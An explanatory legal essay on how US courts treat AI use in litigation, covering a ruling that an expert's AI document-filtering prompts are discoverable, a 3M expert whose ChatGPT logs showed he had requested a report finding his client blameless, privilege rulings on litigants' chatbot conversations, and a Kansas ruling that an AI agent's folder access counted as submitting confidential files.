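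*When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), an article by Minerva26, a company that sells a database of discovery rulings, describes the setup. Kaurov used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a server that the Foundation says it rented only for this lawsuit. He reached the models through an API, which lets a program send requests directly, without a chat window. According to the Foundation, the model returned lists of Bates numbers, the serial numbers lawyers stamp on the pages they exchange. Oreskes then read every document on the lists herself. At her deposition she described using "AI as a sieve" and insisted that AI had generated nothing in her report.

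Reading every document the model listed catches irrelevant results but not relevant documents the model missed. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that Shell handed over 50,000 documents, of which 400 discuss flooding, and that the model listed 1,000 documents, including 300 of those 400. Oreskes would have discarded the 700 irrelevant documents as she read, but she would never have seen the 100 flooding documents that the model missed.

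Those 100 would matter little if the model had missed them at random. But a prompt asking for documents that show managers knew the terminal could flood would tend to find warnings and miss an engineer's report that the defences were adequate. Her account of Shell's knowledge could then be one-sided even if every document she quoted was genuine.

Shell argued that it couldn't properly cross-examine Oreskes without the prompts, because it couldn't tell how the AI had affected her opinions or whether it had invented something. Invention is the smaller worry, because a made-up Bates number would lead to no document, or to one she would discard after reading it. The possibility that the AI missed relevant documents is a fair concern, but how much it matters depends on the opinion. If an expert cites a memo to show that managers had heard of the flood risk by a certain year, the memo proves it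 however she found it. If she concludes that the files contain no plan for a severe storm, her opinion depends on whether the search was thorough enough to find one.

The documents are Shell's own, an advantage most opponents lack, so it can look for anything Oreskes missed and confront her with it at trial. But it can't tell whether she read a document and found it unimportant or the model never listed it, and the two possibilities would call for quite different questions.

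### The order of 18 May 2026

The Foundation told Shell in August 2025 that Oreskes had used GPT-4o to filter documents and that it had stored no experimental prompts. After her deposition in September, Shell e-mailed the Foundation a list of deficiencies and new requests, and the Foundation replied with signed objections. In December, Shell and its co-defendants asked the court to order the Foundation to hand over the AI material or, failing that, to impose sanctions for not preserving it, according to the *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil Co* docket in the Climate Litigation Database.

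They had also complained that uploading confidential documents to an outside AI service might violate the protective order. The two sides settled that point in a four-hour meeting in April 2026, after the Foundation explained the Azure setup. They did so without the kind of advance permission that New South Wales requires. They couldn't agree about the prompts and outputs.

Thomas Farrish, a magistrate judge who handles pretrial disputes in the case, held a hearing on 14 May and ruled for Shell four days later. He wrote his order into the docket, the court's list of filings, without a separate opinion. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) calls the order apparently the first federal decision to make an expert disclose AI prompts as part of a discoverable method.

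The Foundation had argued that an expert's prompts fall outside discovery. Farrish disagreed: "An expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery" (quoted by the law professor Volokh, 2026). How Oreskes narrowed down Shell's documents was part of her methodology, so the prompts were open to discovery too.

The Foundation also relied on the parties' August 2024 e-mail agreement not to seek drafts of expert reports or experts' communications about their opinions, including "emails, notes, and other correspondence". The Foundation said a prompt was a kind of note. Farrish replied that an agreement must be "quite clear" before it can block relevant evidence, and that a prompt was not obviously a note. ChatGPT was almost two years old by August 2024, so the parties could have mentioned AI if they had meant to cover it.

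Its last argument was that it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes's team had used "search terms" and not prompts, and Shell already had the search terms. Judges normally accept a party's word that something doesn't exist. But Kaurov had said in a sworn declaration that he used prompts and outputs "interactively" to find potentially relevant documents, and Farrish held that this gave Shell a solid reason to doubt the claim.

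At the deposition, Shell's lawyer used "prompt" to suggest that the AI did the thinking, and Oreskes objected to that suggestion. Technically, though, Minerva26 is right that any text sent to GPT-4o is a prompt. A search engine looks up the words "storm surge" in an index, whereas a language model needs an instruction about what to do with them. With the same search term, an instruction to list documents that mention storm surge would produce a different list from an instruction to list documents in which employees worried about it. Minerva26 calls this surrounding instruction the wrapper prompt, and the Foundation had not disclosed it.

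Farrish ordered the Foundation to revise its written answers by 1 June and to disclose "any artificial intelligence prompts and/or queries" that Oreskes or her team had used for the report. If a diligent search turned up nothing, the Foundation could say so under oath, but it would face sanctions if that proved untrue. He made no finding that prompts existed and imposed no sanctions. The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026), a summary of the court file, stresses that the order was narrow. Farrish did not rule on prompts written by lawyers, which raise questions of privilege, or on whether the jury may hear Oreskes.

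### Judge Oliver's ruling in November

On 1 June, the day its answers were due, the Foundation asked the district judge, Vernon Oliver, to suspend the order and overturn it. Oliver suspended the order two days later. The law firm Dechert explains that a district judge overturns a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

The Foundation had some good arguments. The best was that Shell had sent only e-mails and letters, never the formal requests that the rules provide for, and that a court can't punish a party for its answers to an informal e-mail. The Foundation said that even formal requests would have been the wrong way to get material from an expert, which requires a deposition or a subpoena. It also argued that the prompts had served only to cull a large collection and were "never considered by the witness in forming her opinions". It objected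 to swearing that nothing existed, because a fragment might turn up in a vendor's logs and expose it to sanctions.

Shell replied that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", according to eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can’t Delay* (2026). The Foundation could have made the same argument, since it was asking for the ordinary rules on formal requests to apply. In June, Minerva26 thought this point was the most likely to decide the matter.

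After hearing argument and letting the Foundation add a fuller account of how the AI had worked, Oliver overruled every objection and affirmed the whole order. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives 6 and 11 November as the dates he signed the ruling, and 20 November as the date of the affirmance. The Foundation must comply by 18 December 2026.

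Oliver also gave a separate ground for the order. He held that Rule 26(a)(2)(B)(i), which governs what an expert's report must contain, covers the prompts the team used to choose what she read, because they are part of "the basis" of her opinions.

This goes further than Farrish did. The other side can obtain material about an expert's method by asking for it, but the basis of an opinion belongs in the report from the start. An expert who follows Oliver's reading would hand over her selection prompts with the report, at level 3 on the disclosure scale, even if nobody had asked about AI. That reading also makes the Foundation's complaint about informal requests much less important, since the duty doesn't depend on a request. Minerva26 points out that in its signed answers of September 2025, the Foundation did not object to receiving the requests by e-mail.

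The provision Oliver chose also weakens the argument that Oreskes never considered the prompts. Rule 26 uses "considered" for facts and data, and Oreskes could truthfully say she considered the documents but not the instructions Kaurov gave the model. The word "basis," which Oliver relied on, isn't tied in the same way to what the witness personally looked at. That seems fair, because otherwise an expert could avoid disclosing any search by having an assistant type it.

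It is hard to decide how much of an expert's working process should be disclosed. A historian's opinion also rests, in a loose sense, on the catalogue searches she ran and the boxes her assistant opened, and historians don't attach those to their reports. Melissa Weberman, who leads the electronic discovery group at the law firm Arnold & Porter, told Clark that some people use AI almost like Google, and "we have never thought that Google entries would be discoverable". Minerva26 instead compares prompts with the instructions given to software that lawyers use to sort documents for discovery, since judges have for years let opponents see that software's search terms and sorting instructions. But lawyers use that software to determine which documents the opponent gets to see, and Shell already had all the documents.

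A workable limit would be to require the prompts only when an expert uses AI to select from a fixed collection and then gives an opinion about that collection. This would cover Oreskes's work, but not an expert who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of propylene and then looks it up in a handbook.

Oliver's ruling applies only to this lawsuit, and other federal judges are free to disagree. Parties can also agree to keep prompts out of discovery. Minerva26 advises lawyers who want this to name prompts, outputs and model settings explicitly in their agreements, and not to rely on words like "notes". If both sides' experts use AI, both sides have a reason to sign such a clause, and then neither the judge nor the jury will see any prompts. In New South Wales, the court decides whether an expert may leave out prompts.

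### Prompts that nobody saved

The Foundation may have very little to hand over on 18 December. Its account of what it kept has changed. In August 2025 it said it had stored no "experimental" prompts. That December, Kaurov wrote in his declaration that he had not preserved "a complete native prompt/output log". At the May 2026 hearing the Foundation told Farrish at least ten times that it had nothing to produce, and by June it maintained that no log existed in any form.

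These statements are consistent, but Kaurov's wording leaves open the possibility that an incomplete log exists. If he used a script to send the requests, for example, the script would contain at least the last version of the instruction he wrapped around the search terms. Shell could then see how the final filter worked, but not how he had adjusted it earlier.

Microsoft may have had copies of the prompts and outputs, since Minerva26 notes that the Azure service can keep them for a time to check for abuse. Minerva26 argues that the Foundation has to ask for them because Kaurov was Microsoft's customer. But the Foundation says the review ended in July 2025, ten months before Farrish's order, so anything Microsoft held temporarily is probably gone.

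A judge can act when a party should have preserved electronic material for a lawsuit but lost it by not taking reasonable steps to keep it, and nothing can replace it. The harshest penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The officials who used Signal in the humanities grants case escaped sanctions partly because the plaintiffs hadn't shown such intent, and Farrish made no finding of bad faith against the Foundation either. Shell is more likely to use the gap against Oreskes than to win sanctions. When Minerva26 wrote in June, the defendants already had a motion before Oliver to exclude her testimony.

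Experts can't fill such a gap from memory. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes an earlier case in which an expert had double-checked his calculations with a chatbot. On the stand he couldn't recall his prompts, name the chatbot's sources or explain its methods. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI use in expert evidence and that a judge should examine such evidence at a hearing before admitting it. Someone else could have redone his arithmetic without his prompts, but nobody can redo an interactive search of a large collection that way when the searcher changed the wording as the results came in.

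Oreskes could still defend her selection without the prompts if her team has kept the lists of Bates numbers. She could read a random sample of the documents that the model left out and count the relevant ones. With the invented numbers above, the model left out 49,000 documents, of which 100 were about flooding. A sample of 300 would contain none of those 100 more than half the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the model had missed nothing relevant. She would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding even one. That is much of the reading she used AI to avoid, but it would test what matters most, whether the model left out important documents.

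### The 3M expert

On 24 January 2020 an explosion at Watson Grinding and Manufacturing, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Federal investigators found that propylene, a flammable gas, had leaked from a faulty hose and that an employee set it off by switching on a light. Victims sued 3M, arguing that it had failed to maintain the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M blamed Watson Grinding.

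3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer at Knighthawk Engineering, at $475 an hour to support its defence. According to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026), written by another expert witness, 3M paid $90,000 for a 30-page report, or about 190 hours of work at that rate.

At first, nobody asked Autenrieth for his prompts. During discovery, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers found a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked as if an AI system had written it. The lawyers stopped Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages.

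*Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a prompt from the court documents in which the expert witness asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M". The report was also to show that 3M was "0% at fault" and, according to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness’ exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*, that his background made him well suited to give this opinion. In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

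According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, the plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the expert's report. Anyone with the logs could compare the two texts, and large parts of the report matched what ChatGPT had first written.

3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead. Normally, each side presents its own experts and attacks the other's. He admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report but stood by his credentials.

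In August 2026 the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30% responsible, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal the verdict and two similar decisions that found it partly responsible.

The other trials make it doubtful that the prompts decided the verdict. Juries in two of them blamed 3M in part, so the plaintiffs may not have needed Autenrieth's help. *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in May 2026 another Houston jury had found 3M not responsible at all in a case brought by business and property owners.

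### What the report alone would have hidden

A juror who had only the 30 pages would have seen an engineer explaining why his client was blameless. That alone proves little, because a company doesn't usually present an expert who thinks it is guilty. The Point's *AI prompts in discovery* (2026), an Australian opinion piece, says people have always suspected that commissioned reports reach the conclusion the client paid for, but could hardly ever prove it. Here the prompt showed that Autenrieth had given ChatGPT the conclusion and asked for a report to support it.

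The report would also have hidden the question about the equipment. The question looks bad coming from someone whose evidence concerned the maintenance of that equipment, but there are innocent reasons to ask it, such as testing whether ChatGPT could identify a particular model. The surrounding conversation should help to show why the question was asked, so the full log is better evidence than the prompt alone, for both Autenrieth and the plaintiffs.

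A bare statement that he had used ChatGPT in drafting would have revealed neither prompt.

The prompts still don't show that 3M was at fault. The jury in May reached the same conclusion that the expert witness had asked ChatGPT to defend. As with the painkiller trial, a slanted instruction is weak evidence that the result is wrong. But it is much stronger evidence against an expert witness than against a statistical analysis, because a reviewer can rerun an analysis and judge it without trusting the statistician. Jurors can't rerun an engineer's judgement, so they have to decide how far to trust him, and it matters a great deal to them whether the opinion is his own.

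The Texas trial took place in a state court, where the federal Rule 26 doesn't apply. Autenrieth used ChatGPT to write the report itself, so in federal court 3M could have argued that the exchanges were drafts, which Rule 26 protects. The Conservation Law Foundation didn't have that argument, because Oreskes didn't use the prompts to draft anything. The law firm Alston & Bird, in a comment that Clark quotes, reads Farrish's order as treating prompts as methodology "rather than protected drafting material", but Farrish didn't have to distinguish between the two in that case.

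If judges did protect drafting prompts, the results would be perverse. Shell could see how Oreskes chose her reading, while a federal plaintiff could not see an instruction to find a client blameless. The committee's 2010 explanation suggests a better answer, because it leaves the other side free to ask how an expert developed an opinion. An instruction that dictates the conclusion is about the opinion, even if it is worded as a request for a draft. Spencer Fane's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* separates AI that locates information from AI that helps to form opinions, and notes that Farrish ordered disclosure even for the former. It would be odd to require less disclosure from an expert who used AI to help form an opinion.

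Using a chatbot to find literature falls between Oreskes's search and Autenrieth's ghostwriter. In a youth climate trial in Vancouver, an expert witness relied on ChatGPT for sources. The other side can check part of this work without the prompts by looking up each source and reading it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a Minnesota case, that kind of check was enough to expose citations to nonexistent articles in a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. The court emphasised that it did not fault him for using AI in his research. The prompt matters for the sources that an expert doesn't cite. Asking for the main studies on a question and asking for studies that support one answer could both produce a list of genuine papers, and a reader couldn't tell from the list which request the expert had made.

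### Asking before the dispute

In Connecticut the prompts were probably gone before anyone asked for them. Kaurov ran the review between March and July 2025, and Shell learned about it in August. Oliver's ruling came more than a year later, too late to recover any lost prompts. A duty to attach prompts would have helped only if Kaurov had known about it before he started, so experts would need to learn of such a rule when lawyers hire them. Spencer Fane's lawyers similarly advise their clients to capture prompts, refinements, settings and outputs as the work happens.

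Keeping the prompts would have taken little work, because a program that sends requests through an API can save each request and answer to a file with a few extra lines of code. The dispute has lasted sixteen months, from the Foundation's statement in August 2025 to the deadline in December 2026, and has involved two judges. A dated log would also have shown which searches came before Oreskes served her report on 1 May 2025, about halfway through the review. The later searches can't have contributed to the report, and the Foundation's account doesn't make clear which those were.

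The two cases also show how much discovery depends on whether an expert's AI tool happened to keep a log. ChatGPT keeps a user's conversations by default, so Autenrieth had 350 pages to hand over. Oreskes's team used a private server to protect Shell's confidential documents, and that more careful setup left no log. An expert who wanted to avoid embarrassment could wrongly conclude that it is best to use a tool that keeps no log. A duty to keep prompts would at least treat both experts alike.

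Whether anyone asked for the prompts also depended on luck. Oreskes disclosed her use of AI, and a sixteen-month dispute followed. Autenrieth's use came to light only because his papers included an odd document, a citation overlay, and a lawyer recognised its style. If he had deleted it, the trial might have gone ahead with his report and without the prompts.

An advance requirement to attach prompts would have helped 3M most. It paid for the report and seems to have learned how Autenrieth wrote it at about the same time as its opponents did. Plagiarism Today asks whether 3M's contract with him had a clause on AI, and nobody outside the case knows. If Autenrieth had had to attach his prompts, 3M's lawyers would have read them before serving the report and would surely have looked for another engineer.

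More probably, Autenrieth would never have typed that prompt. His prompts were revealing because he didn't expect strangers to read them. An expert who knows that the court will see every prompt will ask for a balanced assessment, and may get a better report. He may also say what he wants in a conversation that he doesn't disclose. Will Moye, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told Koebler's outlet that lawyers must make sure their experts work sincerely, "knowing you can subpoena the prompts". As that warning spreads, experts will write their prompts more carefully, and discovery will turn up fewer prompts like the one about 3M, even without a new rule.

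That is a loss for opposing lawyers, but a modest one for the courts, which need reliable reports more than embarrassing prompts. The worry that disclosure discourages frank questions also carries less weight for expert witnesses than for most people. They are paid to explain how they reached their opinions, and they already expect a hostile lawyer to question them about it under oath.

Attaching the full log would be excessive, since few judges would read 350 pages of chat, and Kaurov's log might have been far longer. An expert could attach only the instructions that set the method or the conclusion, which in Oreskes's case might have filled a page, and keep the rest for the other side to inspect. But experts could leave out damaging prompts, as Autenrieth would probably have left out the one about 0% fault. The other side therefore needs access to the complete log without first having to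 prove that the report is flawed.

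## Privilege and confidential material: Heppner, Warner and later rulings

The law protects much of what lawyers and their clients do in private to prepare a case. On 10 February 2026 two US judges reached opposite results on whether that protection extends to conversations with a chatbot. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, let prosecutors read a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthony Patti, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan, refused to make a woman who was suing a company reveal how she had used ChatGPT.

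### Heppner's reports on his own defence

Rakoff (2026) gave his written reasons in *United States v. Heppner* on 17 February. Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, a business executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make. FBI agents searched his home in November and seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, and the prosecutors agreed not to read them until Rakoff ruled.

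Rakoff found that Heppner's documents lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege: a communication between client and lawyer, confidentiality, and the purpose of legal advice.

Claude isn't a lawyer, and Rakoff wrote that this alone disposed of the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using a word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that this comparison would hurt Heppner's case, because every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

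The exchanges weren't confidential either. Heppner had used a consumer version of Claude, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*. Under the privacy policy Rakoff cited, Anthropic collected users' inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and reserved the right to disclose them to third parties, including regulators, even without a subpoena.

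Rakoff called the question of purpose a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them, but admitted that they hadn't told him to. Rakoff therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and decided that he didn't, because Claude disclaims giving any. When the prosecutors asked Claude, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer. This reasoning is the weakest part of the opinion, because Heppner's reports outlined legal arguments, so he seems to have wanted something very like legal advice despite the disclaimer.

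Heppner's reports didn't become privileged when he later sent them to his lawyers. He had also typed into Claude some things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff held that sharing this information with Claude and Anthropic waived any privilege in it.

Heppner's claim to work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of a lawsuit, failed for a different reason. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner had written the reports on his own initiative, and they didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time, although they influenced it later.

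A stricter contract with Anthropic wouldn't have made Heppner's conversations with Claude privileged, because it would have solved only the confidentiality problem. The privilege might have covered them if his lawyers had told him to use Claude. Rakoff wrote that Claude could then "arguably" have functioned like a trained professional who assists a lawyer, and whose conversations with the client can be privileged. He didn't have to decide the point, so companies can't rely on it yet.

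### Warner's use of ChatGPT

Sohyon Warner is suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination. Her lawyers withdrew, and she now represents herself. Gilbarco asked for "all documents and information" about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the request for several reasons. Gilbarco filed its motion 18 days after the discovery deadline. The material was irrelevant, or so slightly relevant that the request was disproportionate. Even if it were otherwise discoverable, it would be protected as work product.

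Patti relied on the wording of Rule 26, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit "by or for another party or its representative". A person without a lawyer is still a party, so Warner could claim the protection herself.

Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived work-product protection by typing her thoughts into ChatGPT. Judge Patti answered that telling an outsider generally waives attorney-client privilege, but work product loses its protection only if it goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one. He added that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even though a company runs them. He agreed with Warner that Gilbarco's theory would end work-product protection for material written in almost any modern drafting program.

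In the same order, Patti denied Warner access to two reports of Gilbarco's internal investigations after reading them privately. He wrote that each side was trying to obtain the other's thought processes while shielding its own, and he would not order either to disclose them.

| | Heppner | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Criminal, securities fraud | Civil, employment discrimination |
| User of the AI | A defendant whose lawyers hadn't asked him to use it | A plaintiff without a lawyer |
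| How the other side sought the material | The FBI seized it with a search warrant | Gilbarco requested it in discovery |
| Attorney-client privilege | Refused, because Claude isn't a lawyer and its terms allow disclosure | Not decided |
| Work product | Refused, because no lawyer wrote or ordered the documents | Granted, because a party prepared the material herself |
| Importance of the tool's terms | Defeated confidentiality, which mattered only for attorney-client privilege | Not examined, because a provider isn't an opponent |

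*The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, treats the two rulings as consistent because Heppner acted apart from his lawyers and Warner had none. The facts did differ in that way, but the judges also disagreed about the law. Patti protected a party's own preparation, while Rakoff expressly rejected an earlier decision from his own court that had done the same.

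McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls that part of Rakoff's ruling surprising. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) points to *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*, a 2025 civil case in which a magistrate judge in Rakoff's court had reached "precisely the opposite conclusion" on work product. In civil cases, the text of Rule 26 supports Patti's reading. The criminal rules also exempt a defendant's own documents from prosecutors' discovery requests, but Rakoff held that this exemption didn't apply because the FBI had seized the documents. If Heppner's exchanges had never been in his house, prosecutors might have had no way to request them from him.

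### Prompts that lawyers write

Lawyers' prompts have the strongest protection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in California, the plaintiffs had used ChatGPT before they sued to test whether it could summarise their books. In August 2024 the court held that the prompts their lawyers wrote were opinion work product, which opponents can almost never obtain, because they contained the lawyers' mental impressions. In May 2025, in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, another judge of the same court protected both the prompts lawyers wrote while investigating Claude and the outputs they received.

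The plaintiffs in *Tremblay* had used some of the ChatGPT material in their complaint. According to Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* (2026), the court limited any waiver to the material the complaint relied on. Tests left out of the complaint stayed private, including any in which ChatGPT failed to summarise a book. That rule suits a lawsuit, where the opponent can run its own tests, as OpenAI easily could. If a drug regulator applied the same rule to the invented painkiller trial, it would see analysis D but not learn of A, B and C.

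Work-product protection doesn't cover everything a company does with AI during a lawsuit. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, for copyright infringement. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data on their own use of AI, but refused Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or protected.

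### Litigants who prompt without a lawyer's instruction

The rulings that followed *Heppner* and *Warner* mostly concern people who use a chatbot on their own. Archie Morgan, who is suing the company V2X for discrimination without a lawyer, refused to name the AI tool he used. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) held on 30 March that Rule 26 protected his AI material. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She reasoned that courts hold people without lawyers to the same standards as people who have them, so they deserve the same protection.

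Dominguez Braswell also differed from Rakoff on confidentiality. Google holds millions of people's e-mails, she reasoned, and nobody concludes that those people have given up all privacy. She thought the argument was stronger for chatbots, because companies design them to engage people and the chatbots invite users to disclose sensitive information. In her view, it was therefore reasonable to expect some privacy, even from a provider that collects data.

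The judge gave Morgan ten days to name the AI tool he had used. Morgan claimed that his choice of software would reveal his strategy but couldn't explain how. The judge ordered the disclosure because Morgan had apparently put V2X's confidential documents into the tool, and V2X was entitled to know which one it was. Naming the tool is part of level 2 on the disclosure scale, and Morgan could do it without disclosing any of his prompts.

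In New York, the plaintiffs in a business dispute subpoenaed OpenAI instead of the user, John Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. They asked for the prompts, uploads and answers he had used to draft court papers, and any that mentioned the plaintiffs or the case. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, cancelled the subpoena on 4 June because she found *Morgan* more persuasive than *Heppner*. But she warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and that he risked sanctions if he broke the court's rules on AI.

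A Texas ruling from the day before is more striking because the user was in much the same position as Heppner. Kris Tate, an executive of Tate Group Automotive, had lawyers but discussed his company's case with ChatGPT on his own. Judge Grant Dorfman protected the conversations and expressly rejected *Heppner*. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the result to the Texas rule, which covers material prepared "by or for a party". The federal civil rule is worded almost identically, so the Texas wording explains less than Minerva26 suggests. The bigger difference may be that Rakoff applied judge-made doctrine in a criminal case.

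Dorfman read the chats privately before he ruled. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he ordered Tate Group to produce certain pages that weren't work product. He also told the company to list every document from the other side that it had put into ChatGPT. The list gives an opponent some idea of what mattered to Tate, but much less than Tate's questions to ChatGPT would.

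Two weeks later, on 16 June, a Massachusetts judge reached the opposite result. In *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, the plaintiff's girlfriend had used ChatGPT to draft a response letter and other documents, which she e-mailed to him. According to Costello and Tierney's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026), Judge Debra Squires-Lee ordered him to produce them. New England Biz Law Update (2026) reports that she distinguished *Morgan* because the plaintiff had experienced lawyers who had played no part in the decision to use ChatGPT.

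All of these rulings come from trial-level judges, so none binds another court. People without lawyers have won each time. Represented clients who used a chatbot on their own initiative have lost in New York's federal court and in Massachusetts but won in Texas.

### Airbnb's files and the agent on Tillman's computer

A litigant's prompts can stay protected as work product even if putting confidential material in them violates a protective order. Sharing work product waives its protection only if an opponent is likely to get it, whereas a protective order typically forbids disclosure to anyone outside a short list of people. Minerva26 points out that "disclosure" therefore has two meanings in these disputes. Dorfman left open whether Tate Group had broken its protective order by giving documents to ChatGPT.

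On 2 December 2026 Jennifer Wieland, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, ruled that an AI agent's access to a folder counted as submission under a protective order (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). The order applies in Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer. It requires anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool to certify in writing first that the tool can delete the material, that unauthorised people can't see it and that the environment is secure.

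Airbnb sent Tillman marketing data, settlement agreements and an expert's report. In April it reminded him of the procedure to follow before "uploading" its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. He kept the files in a folder on his own hard drive and gave Codex permission to read it. Codex is an OpenAI agent that ran as a desktop program under his ChatGPT account. At his deposition in July he said, "Nothing has been uploaded." He also admitted that AI had examined the expert's report.

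Wieland held that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. Tillman had proposed counting a file as submitted only if the program intentionally selected, retrieved, indexed or reviewed it. She called this narrower definition unnecessary and noted that he would have violated it too. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it where his AI tools could not access it, and made him pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion. But she refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the court papers he had written with AI.

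The ruling fits how agents work, because an agent can send a file's contents elsewhere while the file stays on the hard drive. When Codex opens a document, the software returns the text to the model as a tool result, and a commercial model normally runs on the provider's computers. People think of uploading as something they do with a button, so a rule that uses only the word "upload" is easy to break without noticing.

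Other judges have set their own conditions. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell barred both sides from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless the contract prohibits the provider from training on the material and from sharing it, except where the service requires sharing. The contract must also require the provider to delete the material on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap tools, and that people without lawyers would suffer most, since they can rarely afford the business versions that big firms buy.

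In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, another Kansas case, the judge let parties use AI on discovery material, confidential or not, only in secure, private systems, according to Boehning and Toal of the law firm Paul Weiss. A party must also give written notice before using an AI tool, partly because of European data protection law, according to Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026). In litigation against the games company Roblox, a California judge refused to add AI terms to a protective order because his standing order already covered AI tools, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026).

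### Copies in the transcript

A complete agent transcript includes tool results, so it contains whatever the agent read. If Codex opened a settlement agreement, the log would contain its text, or at least the part the program returned. The agent might also quote a clause in its reasoning, save a summary and repeat the figures in its answer. Moving the original file out of the folder would not remove these copies. The invented painkiller transcript looks harmless because its tool results are only estimates and p-values. A real agent would probably print a few rows of the data first to see what the columns contained, and those rows would describe patients.

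Redaction and closed tools protect confidential material at different stages. Redacting the filed copy limits what the recipient sees, but the AI provider may already have the original. A closed tool, whose provider can't train on or share what users enter, limits what happens to the material outside the author's organisation during use. Its transcript still contains as much confidential text as any other, which becomes a problem when somebody has to file it.

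Tillman told Airbnb that he could delete his case folder and the outputs on his machine but couldn't vouch for what the provider stored or backed up. Hardly any customer could vouch for that. A model that runs entirely on the user's own computers would avoid this problem, though a person in Tillman's position may not have the equipment or skill to run a good one.

Redaction also makes a transcript less useful to the reader. Software can find most names and account numbers, but a person has to recognise a paraphrased trade secret or legal advice. If the painkiller company blacked out every tool result to be safe, the reviewer would learn that the agent had run four analyses but not what they found. It would be better to replace the raw data with the file's name and a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and leave the estimates and p-values visible. A regulator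 that already has the dataset could then confirm that the agent used the same one.

Transcripts can also make some disclosure easier. Tate Group had to work out which documents it had put into ChatGPT. An agent's log normally names each file it opens, so a program could extract a list of those files without revealing the user's prompts.

### If an agency required the prompts

Privilege is a much narrower objection to filing prompts with an agency than these disputes might suggest. Suppose FDA required the painkiller company to file its prompts. The company ran the analysis to get its drug approved, and the statistician who asked the agent to estimate the drug's effect wasn't talking to a lawyer or preparing for a lawsuit. Neither *Warner* nor *Morgan* would help the company, because both protect preparation for litigation. New York's rule is stricter still, covering only material prepared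 "solely" for litigation.

The objection becomes serious when a lawyer joins the conversation. Suppose the company's lawyer opens the same session after line 8 and asks the agent whether patients could sue if the report leaves out analyses A, B and C. If the company expects to be sued, the lawyer's question is probably opinion work product, as in *Tremblay*. The statistician's request for an estimate isn't protected. The transcript would contain both, and the agent's answer to the lawyer would discuss the statistician's results.

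If the company filed everything, patients' lawyers could later argue that it had waived protection for the legal advice and perhaps for other documents on the same subject. FDA's duty to keep trade secrets confidential wouldn't settle that argument. A court would have to decide whether a filing required by a rule counts as a voluntary waiver. Until one did, lawyers would advise clients to keep legal questions out of any agent whose log might go to an agency. That advice is easy to follow when the lawyer can open a separate session.

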